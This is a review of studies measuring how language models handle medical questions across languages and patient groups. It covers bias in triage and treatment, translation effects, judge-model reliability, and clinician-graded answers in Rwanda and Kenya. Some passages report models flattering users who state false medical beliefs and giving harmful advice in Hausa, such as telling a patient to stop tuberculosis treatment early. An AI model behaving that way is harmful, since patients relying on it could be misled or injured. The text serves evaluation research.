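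When a prompt doesn't name a country, a model may infer one from the language. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same two-week headache with blurred vision to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The model rated the danger almost equally in all six, but it sent the patient to an emergency room in 30% of the English runs and none of the Japanese or Hindi runs. Adding to the Hindi prompt that the patient was in the United States raised the rate to 73%, and adding to the English prompt that the patient was in Mumbai lowered it to zero.

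Wong concludes that the model treated a Hindi speaker as being in India and applied what it had learned about care there. That could be sensible for a patient in Delhi, but not for one in San Francisco. Location doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the rate was still 97% in Chinese and 40% in English when every version placed the patient in the United States. The test covered one set of symptoms and involved no doctors, so it can't show which rate was right.

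In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether medical models adapt treatments to African countries. They compiled over 130 pairs of a country and a herbal remedy used there, keeping only remedies with published evidence of safety and of results comparable to a standard drug. Each multiple-choice question offered two herbal and two Western treatments, and one of each kind was suitable. They tested five models. One of them, BioMistral-7B, chose a herbal treatment 52% of the time when given only the options and 98% of the time when also given the patient's country and condition.

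This need not be adaptation, because the full question asked for a "traditional medicinal herbal plant" and the model only had to follow the instruction. It chose the right plant in 49.5% of cases and the wrong one in 48.7%, which is no better than chance. The best of the five models, UltraMedicalLLM-70B, chose the right plant in 52% of cases and the wrong one in 38%. The models had learned to associate herbal remedies with African patients, but were poor at matching remedies to the conditions they treat.

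In a second test, three small models had to complete a sentence with either a herbal or a Western treatment. Without examples in the prompt, they gave the Western treatment a higher probability in 73–80% of pairs. To find out why, Nimo and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method starts with the prompt stripped of its cultural details and changes it into the full prompt in small steps, measuring at each step how strongly each token affects the probability of a treatment and then adding up the effects. The African details favoured the Western treatment about as often as the herbal one, so the preference came mostly from what the models had learned in training. Adding a few examples to the prompt usually weakened the preference, but telling UltraMedicalLLM-8B what role to play strengthened it.

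Favoring Western treatment isn't necessarily a bias. For malaria, a proven drug such as artemether-lumefantrine is the better recommendation wherever the patient can get it. The names of common drugs also appear far more often in training text than the names of African plants, which makes a model more likely to produce them regardless of any bias. The tests are stronger evidence of missing knowledge than of prejudice.

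### How scarce data contribute

If little training text describes a group of patients, a model may fall back on what is true of the majority, as in knowledge overshadowing. None of these experiments measured how much training text described each group, so they don't test this explanation directly. The vignettes about Americans suggest that the kind of text matters as well as the amount. Black patients appeared too often in vignettes of diseases that writers associate with them, possibly because medical authors mention a patient's race mainly when it fits the disease. That would leave few descriptions of Black patients with other illnesses.

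When models lack local information, their answers default to what is typical of better-documented places. In Wong's test, saying that the English-speaking patient was in the United States changed the advice only slightly, which is consistent with the United States already being the model's default. Models from other countries have their own defaults. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to leave minority ethnic groups out of teaching cases.

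Scarce data also make bias harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues had 60 test cases for health coaching, and GPT-4's EOD between Black and Hispanic patients was 15 points. If half of the 60 patients reached their goal and were split equally between two groups, each group would have 15 people, and one person would change a group's rate by nearly 7 points. By a standard rule of thumb, reliably detecting a 10-point gap between two separate groups takes about 400 patients in each when the rates are near 50%, and a 5-point gap takes about 1,600. Few clinics have that many records from a small ethnic group, and privacy rules often keep such records from researchers.

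Writing each case in two versions reduces the number of patients needed, but a study can still be too small. With 20 notes in the invented X-ray example, about four recommendations would change. Even if all four changes went against the street vendor, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. A small study that finds no significant gap may therefore have missed a serious one.

### Whether the results hold for another judge

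A large test can also give misleading results if it relies on one model to judge the answers. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on mental health questions that varied in the patient's race, gender and writing style. Three judge models then labelled the answers for home care, clinic visits and other resources, the same categories Gourabathina and colleagues used.

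The judges barely agreed. Liu and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each labelled at random but said "yes" as often as it usually does. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average kappa was 0.118, far below the 0.6 that researchers often require of human judges. Two judges agreed 97.6% of the time on whether an answer recommended tests or specialists, but their kappa was zero because both said "no" for nearly every answer.

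The choice of judge could reverse a result. The team compared answers to detailed prompts with answers to vague ones. In one judge's ratings of these answers, the vague prompts led to significantly more advice to visit a clinician, while in another judge's ratings of the same answers they led to significantly less. Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation for a difference, but the difference may still come from how a particular judge rates answers.

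None of the judges' labels showed significant differences by race or gender in the treatment advice. This is weak evidence that the models were fair, since such unreliable labels could miss a real gap. It also does not refute the findings on patients' messages. Gourabathina and colleagues used a small judge related to one of those that performed badly here, but they checked its labels by hand. A judge that is too lenient would also treat the answers to both versions of a message alike. A judge whose labels depend on the style of an answer is a greater problem, because a dramatic message may get an answer with a different tone but the same advice.

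Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how closely they agree. A stronger judge may also help. In the *MIRA* test, GPT-5.4-mini's scores for missing information agreed well with human scores (weighted kappa 0.79).

Some tests avoid the problem by using questions with known answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes one, FairMedQA, on which twelve models showed accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 points between demographic groups. The paper also cites a study of emergency triage that used patients' actual outcomes to decide which changes in priority were harmful. In that study, models made harmful changes when a patient was homeless or had a history of psychiatric illness or drug use, but not because of race, language or insurance.

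## Matched questions: how answers change between languages

Researchers can test the effect of language by asking a model the same question in two or more languages. Suppose a nurse asks in English how to treat malaria and the model names the recommended drug. If it names a banned drug when she asks in Hausa, the model has learned the correct treatment but doesn't reliably give it in Hausa. A test in Hausa alone couldn't show whether the model had learned the treatment at all.

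The comparison is fair only if the two questions match. Most teams write or collect questions in English and translate them with software. *HealMed* (2026), a test with 1,000 medical examples in each of nine languages, measured how much correcting such translations changes scores. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translated item, and 14 models answered the multiple-choice and logic questions before and after the corrections. Although the experts had rated the original translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, their corrections raised or lowered scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. A gap of a few points on a machine-translated test may therefore come from the translation.

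Translating questions also favors the language they were first written in. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages. On questions first written in English, the models did significantly worse in most other languages, including high-resource ones. On questions first written in Spanish, the differences among high-resource languages were much smaller. The models did far worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu in both cases, so the source language explains some of English's usual lead but not the deficit in low-resource languages.

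Researchers also disagree about whether the answers should match. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) contrasts the view that any difference in answers between languages is an error with the view that answers should fit the local context. A question in Hausa probably comes from Nigeria or Niger, where the recommended treatment may differ from the American one. One solution is to judge the answers in both languages by the same country's guidelines.

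### How a shortage of text could affect answers

Models may give worse answers in some languages partly because they have seen too few documents in them. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a public collection of more than 4 billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. On seven general language tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. Gemma 2 27B averaged 80.6 in English but only 43.5 in the African languages. Both developers could draw on the same public web, so the amount of text there can't be the only cause.

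Splitting words into more tokens is another possible cause. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that one of OpenAI's tokenizers, the software that splits text, produces 1.22 tokens per English word. The typical African language needs 1.88 times as many, and N'Ko, which has its own script, needs 8.92 times as many. In *The Token Tax* (2025), which covered ten models and 16 African languages, accuracy tended to fall as the number of tokens per word rose. The largest drop was 18.5 points for each extra token per word, but the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the analyses. The effect of splitting is also hard to separate from the effect of scarce data, because tokenizers learn to keep common words whole and so split languages with little text the most. Hausa, however, needs only 1.35 times as many tokens as English, the smallest increase among the African languages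 tested, so splitting is a weak explanation for failures in Hausa.

Developers who lack natural text often train on machine translations. Yang and colleagues compiled more than 800,000 medical entries in 20 languages this way and used them to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores rose by nearly 40% on average relative to the original models, and more than tripled in one low-resource case. But the test questions came from the same translation process, so the models may partly have learned its wording, and a mistranslated medical term could appear in both the training data and the test without anyone noticing. Yang and colleagues didn't compare these models with ones trained on text by native speakers, so the harm from translated training text remains unmeasured.

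The last possibility is that a model stores most of its medical knowledge in English and can't always use it in other languages. *NaijaFacts* (2026) proposes a framework that uses facts about Nigeria to separate a model's language ability from its knowledge. The distinction matters because a singleton fact, one that appears only once in the training data, is rare in any language, while a standard treatment may be hard for the model to recall only when the question is in Hausa.

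A model can fail to understand the question, find the knowledge, or write the answer. The *HealMed* results suggest that writing is only part of the problem. Multiple-choice and logic questions require no writing, yet the 14 models averaged 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. When ten models had to write answers, a judge model flagged problems with medical terms in 50% of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones. It also flagged 17% of the Swahili answers and 31% of the Zulu ones for using the wrong language or mixing languages.

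### GPT-3.5 in four languages

Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) made one of the first large comparisons of this kind in *Better to Ask in English*. They took 2,070 health questions from three English collections, translated them into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and put them to GPT-3.5. The same model then compared each answer with an expert's. The table adds up the results for the three collections.

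| GPT-3.5's answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complete and appropriate than the expert's | 90% | 80% | 77% | 54% |
| Contradicted the expert's | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

GPT-3.5 overrated its own answers, scoring nine-tenths of those in English above the experts', so the differences between languages are more informative than the ratings themselves. Medical experts checked 103 of its judgements in each language and agreed with about 94% in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 78% in Chinese and 84% in Hindi. The team found only one qualified checker for Hindi. Even allowing for errors in GPT-3.5's judgements, a tenfold rise in contradictions from English to Hindi is too large to dismiss.

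Jin and colleagues also asked each question ten times in each language and measured how similar the answers were. Consistency was lower than in English by up to 9% in Spanish, 28% in Chinese and 51% in Hindi, depending on the measure and the collection. Some of the measures compared only wording. Two answers can give the same advice in different words, so these figures probably overstate how often the medical content changed.

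GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and many languages have far less data than Hindi. The study showed that a health question could get a worse answer in another major language, but later tests are needed to show whether this is still true and for which models.

### May tuberculosis treatment stop after two months?

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, July 2026) tested the kind of model that a clinic without internet could use. The team wrote four questions each about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and a fluent speaker wrote matching versions in Hausa. For each disease, one question asked for the treatment, one described an emergency, one invited a dangerous mistake, and one asked whether a traditional remedy was enough. Five locally run models with 4 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions, as did one frontier model accessed through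 Google's Gemini service.

In one of the tuberculosis questions, a patient feels well after two months of treatment and asks whether they can stop. Nigeria's guidelines require six months of treatment. Patients take isoniazid, rifampicin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol for the first two months, then isoniazid and rifampicin for another four. Stopping early is dangerous because surviving bacteria can become resistant to rifampicin. The question also tests whether a model will echo the patient, because it suggests the wrong answer.

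Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers independently against the guidelines. The invented answers below show how the scale would apply to this question.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "No. Keep taking your medicine until you have completed six months." | 2 (correct) |
| "Speak to a health worker before changing your medicine." | 1 (vague, but not dangerous) |
| Text that a Hausa speaker can't understand | 0 (wrong or useless) |
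| "Yes. If you feel well, you can stop." | −1 (harmful) |

The five local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Good and harmful answers cancel out, so an average near zero can include both. Gemma 2 9B had the highest Hausa score of the local models, at 0.67, down from 1.83 in English. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 1.83 to −0.33.

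The frontier model's result rests on only eight responses. The study collected 128 in total, and 120 of them came from five local models answering 12 questions in two languages. Gabriel and colleagues report excluding several of the frontier model's calls because of service errors. The published averages for each disease are consistent only if its eight responses were to the four tuberculosis questions, once in each language. Separating these eight responses from the rest gives a fairer comparison.

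| Questions | Models | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Five local | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Sickle cell disease | Five local | 1.85 | −0.30 |
| Tuberculosis | Five local | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Tuberculosis | Frontier | 2.00 | 1.75 |

On the same tuberculosis questions, the frontier model still did far better. An average of 1.75 over four answers means three correct answers and one vague one, so the model can't have told the patient in Hausa to stop treatment. But four answers about one disease are too few to support the team's conclusion that frontier models in general are competent in Hausa. The drop in the local models' scores is much better established, since it appears in every model and for every disease.

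The local models failed in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language spoken on the other side of the continent. BioMistral wrote text that the raters couldn't identify as any language, and Gemma 2 often refused to answer. Fluent advice to stop treatment could do more damage than unreadable text, which a patient is unlikely to act on. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 gave the most harmful answers.

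The two models fine-tuned for medicine, BioMistral and MedGemma 4B, did respectably in English, but in Hausa they did no better than general models of similar size, and often worse. Gabriel and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning was done in English and may have weakened the models' other languages, but they couldn't test this without the training data. MedGemma may also have failed simply because it ran out of time on most Hausa prompts and returned nothing.

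The raters agreed well on correctness (κ = 0.70) but poorly on harm (κ = 0.22). They gave the same harm rating to 82.8% of the answers, but most answers were harmless, so much of this agreement could be expected by chance. Nearly all of the 22 disagreements concerned evasive or unintelligible answers to questions about emergencies. One rater counted these as harmful because the patient would not learn that she needed urgent care, while the other considered only what the text advised. In the original ratings, 38% of local models' answers in Hausa were harmful, compared with 5% in English. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the team settled on a rule.

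The local models got worse by either rater's scores, but the raters disagreed on whether they were harmful on average. The second rater gave them an average of +0.18 in Hausa, not −0.03. Neither rater had clinical training. The sickle cell result, the worst of the three, is also less reliable because its question about traditional remedies used *agbo*, a Yoruba word that seemed to confuse the models.

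The study also can't show how much of the harm came from echoing. The team didn't ask a version of the tuberculosis question without the suggestion to stop, so a model that agreed may have been following the patient or may have misunderstood the Hausa. The models answered the same questions well in English, so missing medical knowledge wasn't the problem.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and bias in 15 languages

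*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) covered many more languages and kinds of error. It tested 13 models on 28,800 samples in 15 languages, using questions that GPT-4o wrote from professionally translated American government health information. The high-resource group includes Arabic and Hindi as well as English, the middle group is Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, and the low-resource group is Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

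One hallucination test offered several convincing but wrong options, and the correct answer was "none of the above". Llama 3.2 3B chose it for 73.8% of questions in English and 61.5% in Hausa, Qwen 2 1.5B for 59.2% and 47.0%, and Phi-4-mini for 44.0% and 34.5%. The weaker models did badly in both languages, and their scores depended more on the model than on the language. As with the altered exam questions, a tendency to avoid "none" may explain some of the errors.

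In the honesty test, Ghosh and colleagues instructed models to admit when they were unsure. Phi-4-mini did so in 90.67% of cases in the middle group of languages but in only 24.50% in the low-resource group. Most other models' rates changed much less, with DeepSeek-R1's, for example, falling from 90.67% to 84.00%. A model that stops admitting uncertainty in low-resource languages is dangerous, but the scoring may exaggerate the drop. Ghosh and colleagues searched the answers for set expressions of uncertainty, such as "unsure", and would have missed doubt expressed in unexpected or broken Hausa.

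English had the lowest honesty scores for several models. Gemini 2.5 Pro admitted uncertainty in 73% of cases in English and 99% in Arabic, and Phi-4-mini in 40% in English and 94% in Chinese, possibly because models are more confident in English, sometimes with good reason. Results were similar for questions about drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training. UltraMedical, a medical model, admitted that it didn't know the drug in 39% of cases in the high-resource group and 68% in the low-resource group. A high rate of "I don't know" is good for drugs approved after training, but it would be a failure on a routine question about malaria.

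The team tested sycophancy with users who stated false beliefs, such as a "senior cardiologist" who claims that smoking protects the heart. To score an answer, software converted it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with two reference answers:

score = cos(answer, correct reference) − cos(answer, sycophantic reference)

The cosine, cos, is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings, so a higher score should mean less sycophancy. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.060 in the high-resource languages and 0.039 in the low-resource ones, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.031 and 0.024 respectively. These differences are tiny and hard to interpret. A leaflet that recommends smoking and one that warns against it share a subject and many words, so software may rate them as similar. An unintelligible answer, which resembles neither reference, would score near zero, and so would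 an answer halfway between the two.

Results for individual languages give another reason for doubt. In the test with false experts and laypeople, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.082 in English, 0.015 in Arabic and 0.010 in Hausa. Arabic is in the high-resource group, but its score was almost as low as Hausa's. The score alone can't show whether the model is more sycophantic in Arabic or the software is worse at distinguishing the meanings of Arabic sentences.

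The team measured bias by how often a model filled a gap in a medical sentence with a gender-neutral word and how often it refused to rank patients by traits such as wealth when only one could be treated.

| Test | Model | High-resource | Middle | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 59% | 16% |
| Neutral wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 84% | 53% |
| Neutral wording | DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 53% | 22% |
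| Refusal to rank patients | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 56% | 48% |
| Refusal to rank patients | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| Refusal to rank patients | DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 55% | 35% |

The low-resource languages had the worst results on both tests, but the gender test partly measures grammar. DeepSeek-R1 chose neutral words in 96% of English sentences and only 2% of French ones, even though plenty of French training text exists. French often requires a masculine or feminine form where English allows "they". But the model also scored 0% in Swahili, whose pronouns don't mark gender, so grammar can't be the whole explanation. Refusals to rank patients are better evidence of bias in care, and for the two proprietary models they differed little between languages.

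Another *CLINIC* result conflicts with the idea that the strongest models are stable across languages. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% in high-resource languages to 45% in low-resource ones, where the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 53%. Gemini had nonetheless led the hallucination tests in every language group. The team used automatic text matching to identify the chosen options, which could have marked correct answers wrong if they were formatted unusually. Nobody has checked whether this explains the result, though it might.

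### Vague answers can look accurate

The problem of scoring is worse when a study has no English version for comparison. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, gave four models 99 questions about mpox in Burmese. A language-processing program compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it as following from the reference, contradicting it, or neutral. The hallucination rate was the share of contradictions:

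H = N(contradiction) / [N(follows) + N(neutral) + N(contradiction)]

Without examples in the prompt, the hallucination rate was 19.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% for Gemini 2.5, 8.1% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and 5.05% for SeaLLM 1.5B, a small Southeast Asian model. SeaLLM's low rate doesn't show that it was the most accurate, because 40–50% of its answers were generic and it couldn't give detailed answers to questions that needed medical facts. Each vague answer counts as neutral, which increases the denominator without adding a contradiction, so a model that answered every question with "Mpox is a disease with symptoms" would have a rate near zero.

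Trivedi and colleagues expected answers that were more similar to the reference to contain fewer hallucinations, but they found only a weak relationship. In a separate test with general questions in Armenian, they checked the program's labels by hand and found that it had labelled many true answers as contradictions. The mpox rates are too uncertain to rank the models, and without matched English questions they can't show whether any model did worse in Burmese.

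### Pidgin and other ways of speaking English

Nigerian Pidgin, a low-resource language with about 120 million speakers, takes much of its vocabulary from English. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) wrote 20 cases in standard English, Pidgin and English with Yoruba features for the language part of their audit, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*. Two models had to choose between COVID-19, another kind of pneumonia and no disease.

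| Version of the case | Llama 3.1 8B | N-ATLaS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 80% | 85% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 65% | 55% |
| Yoruba-inflected English | 60% | 75% |

N-ATLaS, a model made for Nigerian languages, did worse in Pidgin than the general model. In half of the Pidgin cases, its diagnosis differed from the one it gave in English. Gabriel and Yusuf call this a "localisation paradox" and suggest that its developers trained it on formal language. A simpler explanation is that Pidgin wasn't one of the model's main languages. According to *NaijaFacts*, N-ATLaS is a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

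With 20 cases, one answer changes the result by 5 percentage points. Llama lost three correct diagnoses in Pidgin and gained none, which would happen by chance one time in four if the wording had no effect. N-ATLaS lost a net six, which is harder to attribute to chance but still not conclusive. The audit is a reason to test models on the way patients speak, but it is too small to show how large the effect is.

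### Rare diseases in ten languages

In one large matched test, language made almost no difference. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) used 4,917 published cases of 360 genetic diseases, each described in ten languages. GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 19.9% of the English cases and in 16.9% to 20.6% of those in the other languages. In Turkish it got 978 cases right, the same number as in English. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, included the right disease in its first ten suggestions less often in English than in any other language (23.2%, compared with 28.0% in Dutch).

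English makes up about 43% of web pages in a large public crawl, while the other nine languages each make up between 1.0% (Czech) and 5.4% (German). The medical literature is even more heavily English. Chimirri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can apply knowledge from English texts to questions in other languages. This seems right, because few of these rare diseases can have much literature in Czech.

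However, the test was much less demanding than a real conversation. Software filled templates with lists of symptoms, using standard medical terms that experts had translated. A patient would describe the same symptoms in everyday words, perhaps with spelling mistakes. The models also had to answer in English, so they only had to read the other nine languages, not write them. A manual check of 100 cases in Italian, German and Spanish found no consistent difference when GPT-4o answered in those languages, but all three are high-resource languages. GPT-4o gave no usable diagnosis for 247 of the Japanese cases, compared with one in English, and the percentages exclude these cases.

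In this test, the lack of data about the diseases mattered far more than the language. In every language, GPT-4o failed to rank the right diagnosis first in about four out of five cases. A Czech doctor whose patient had one of these diseases would gain little by switching to English.

*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning*, from the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, also found that English wasn't always best. It tested GPT-4o and two models each from Anthropic and Google on multiple-choice questions, and the ranking of languages varied between question sets. The models still did worse in several languages with less available text, especially on questions that involved spatial anatomy or culturally specific terms.

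### When the language matters and when the model does

The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all tested in *HealMed*. On multiple-choice and logic questions, these models and the older o4-mini averaged only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six higher-resource languages. They got 79% to 84% right in the three lower-resource languages, while no open or medical model got more than 60%. When the models wrote their own answers, GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 out of 5 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones. These results are much better evidence that frontier models can handle medicine in an African language than the four Hausa answers are.

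Size alone doesn't explain the advantage. Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same overall accuracy in *HealMed*, about 65%, but Qwen, though more than twice as large, lost 26.8 points in the lower-resource languages and Gemma only 9.7. The three medical models lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points, which supports the Hausa finding that English medical ability doesn't carry over automatically. A clinic that chose a local model by its English score or parameter count could easily pick the wrong one.

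Training a model in a language can make up for its smaller size. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested models on checking health claims against supplied evidence in English and ten African languages, and reported two scores for each model and language. By the higher score, AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, scored 84 in Hausa, compared with 70 for the larger Gemma 3 27B. Adaptation doesn't always work, though, as the adapted AfriqueGemma-12B scored 38 in Hausa and the general Gemma 3 12B scored 58. Because the test supplied the evidence, it measured comprehension of Hausa more than medical knowledge.

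The number of documents in a language only roughly predicts how well models do in it. *HealMed* counts Thai as lower-resource, but the average loss in Thai was 5.9 points, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. The loss in Zulu was almost five times as large. Performance can fall further in languages that most tests leave out. In *AfrIFact*, AfriqueQwen-14B scored 92 in English and 82 in Zulu but only 58 in Twi and 55 in Wolof.

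When a frontier model answers medical questions in a language that makes up at least 1% of web text, the language now makes little difference to accuracy, and the difficulty of the subject matters more. In Swahili and Zulu, the choice of model matters most, because the best models lose a few points of accuracy while many local models lose 20 or more. Clinics without a reliable internet connection can't use the best models, so their patients still face most of the accuracy gap between languages. Translating the question into English first may help if the translation is accurate. Good results in Zulu are not enough to assume that a frontier model is safe in languages with as little text as Wolof.

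## Expert grading: how models answer questions from low-income settings

Multiple-choice tests miss some of the errors a model can make when a health worker asks it for advice. A test question about a toddler with diarrhoea might list oral rehydration salts and zinc among four possible treatments, and most models would pick them. A health worker in a village describes the child without listing any treatments, so the model's answer has to include what to give, how much to give and which danger signs to watch for, and it can be wrong on any of these.

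To find such mistakes, researchers ask experienced clinicians to grade whole answers. The graders are usually blinded, meaning they aren't told whether a person or a model wrote an answer. They follow a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, and typically score each criterion from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Recent studies in Rwanda and Kenya used nearly the same 11 criteria, including agreement with guidelines, missing information, the likelihood and severity of harm, and fit with local conditions.

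An average over 11 criteria can hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose a model gives otherwise good advice about the toddler but recommends 200 mg of zinc a day instead of 20 mg. Graders might give it 2 points each for agreement with guidelines, accuracy, likelihood of harm and severity of harm, and 5 points for each of the other seven criteria. The average would be (4 × 2 + 7 × 5) / 11 = 3.9, which looks respectable.

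### False statements and omissions in American cases

Scores from a poor country are easier to interpret if we know how models perform on cases from a rich one. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 20 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The models put the events of each case in order, interpreted the laboratory results and suggested diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical degrees or similar expertise then marked hallucinations in the answers. GPT-4o's hallucination rates were 24.6% for timelines, 18.7% for laboratory results and 22.0% for diagnoses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had rates of 0.5% or lower on every task.

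These rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an answer contains a hallucination. They can't be shares of the 20 cases, because a single case would be 5%. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the cases between 2000 and 2018, so the models may have seen both the cases and their diagnoses in training. That could help explain why Claude and o1 had no hallucinations in their diagnoses.

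The annotators often disagreed about what was wrong. Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either of them used. If two annotators each use three labels and share two, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The index averaged 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for the level of risk.

GPT-4o wrote one timeline for a patient who had weak legs, bruises and teeth that had fallen out. One annotator objected that it left out his stomach bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another said that it did not account for when he had seen a doctor, and a third that it put some findings at the wrong time. The missing operation is an omission rather than a false or unsupported statement, so the published rates include both kinds of error.

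The team also surveyed 75 people about their experience in late 2024, and 37 reported encountering medical hallucinations. These came up most often in literature reviews (38 mentions), but also in diagnosis (15) and treatment recommendations (13). Most rated the impact as moderate or lower, and 51 said they checked answers against other sources. The survey can't measure how often models hallucinate, because people report only the errors they notice. Only 23 respondents were physicians and only four were from Africa, so it is also weak evidence about clinicians in low-resource settings.

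In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) distinguished omissions from harmful advice. They based their test on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The 2026 version covers 20 language models and four medical tools that search reference sources before answering. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 means a doctor should take the action and 1 to 3 means a doctor should not. An error is potentially severe if a model omits an action rated 9 or recommends one rated 1, provided all three raters considered the harm severe.

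By this definition, the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four search tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Harmful recommendations, which made up the rest, aren't necessarily hallucinations either. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with cancer turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction. Gemini correctly described the first reaction as severe, so its mistake was one of judgement. The test measures potentially harmful advice and doesn't give a hallucination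 rate.

Wu and colleagues also give each answer an overall score that weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs four things: one whose omission would be severe, one moderate and two mild. An answer that includes all but the most important covers three-quarters of the list, but only (8 + 1 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1 + 1) = 29% of its weight. This share is called recall. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, which is 100% if it recommended nothing else. The overall score combines the two:

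F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.29 / 1.29 = 0.45

A model graded the answers, and its grades matched physicians' grades about as closely as physicians' grades matched each other (κ = 0.80 and 0.78). But the grading was strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. General models also scored higher when the prompt asked for complete advice, so they had left out some information they could have provided.

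### Models against clinicians in Rwanda and Kenya

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Such workers have limited training and often provide the first care a patient gets. They recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses checked the recordings and kept 5,609, of which 1,133 concerned malaria and 802 concerned mothers and newborns. Five models, 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions.

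Six senior doctors graded the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions. The team dropped 18 because the graders couldn't resolve their disagreements, leaving 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda. In English, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B 3.99. All five models outscored the clinicians. Gemini led the general practitioners by 0.38 to 1.10 points on individual criteria and by 0.83 on average, so they averaged about 3.7. The invented answer with ten times too much zinc scored 3.9.

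The clinicians scored lowest on avoiding omissions of important information (3.38 for general practitioners and 3.28 for nurses) and higher on avoiding irrelevant content (4.02 and 3.99). Omissions were also o3-mini's main weakness, and it scored about 0.2 points below Gemini and GPT-4o on them. Gemini's scores varied little by topic, from 4.32 for water and sanitation to 4.63 for mental health, while the nurses' scores ranged from 3.24 for family planning to 4.08 for maternal and newborn health.

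Meditron's answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians. There is some doubt about DeepSeek R1's result, because the quality comparison includes the model but the cost analysis excludes it as unable to work in Kinyarwanda. The questions also differed between the two languages, though the researchers picked both sets at random.

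The study's translation work is further evidence that GPT-4o reads Kinyarwanda well. The team first used a Rwandan program to translate 2,784 questions into English, and linguists left only 586 of those translations unchanged. The team then used GPT-4o to translate the remaining 2,825, and the linguists left 2,711 unchanged.

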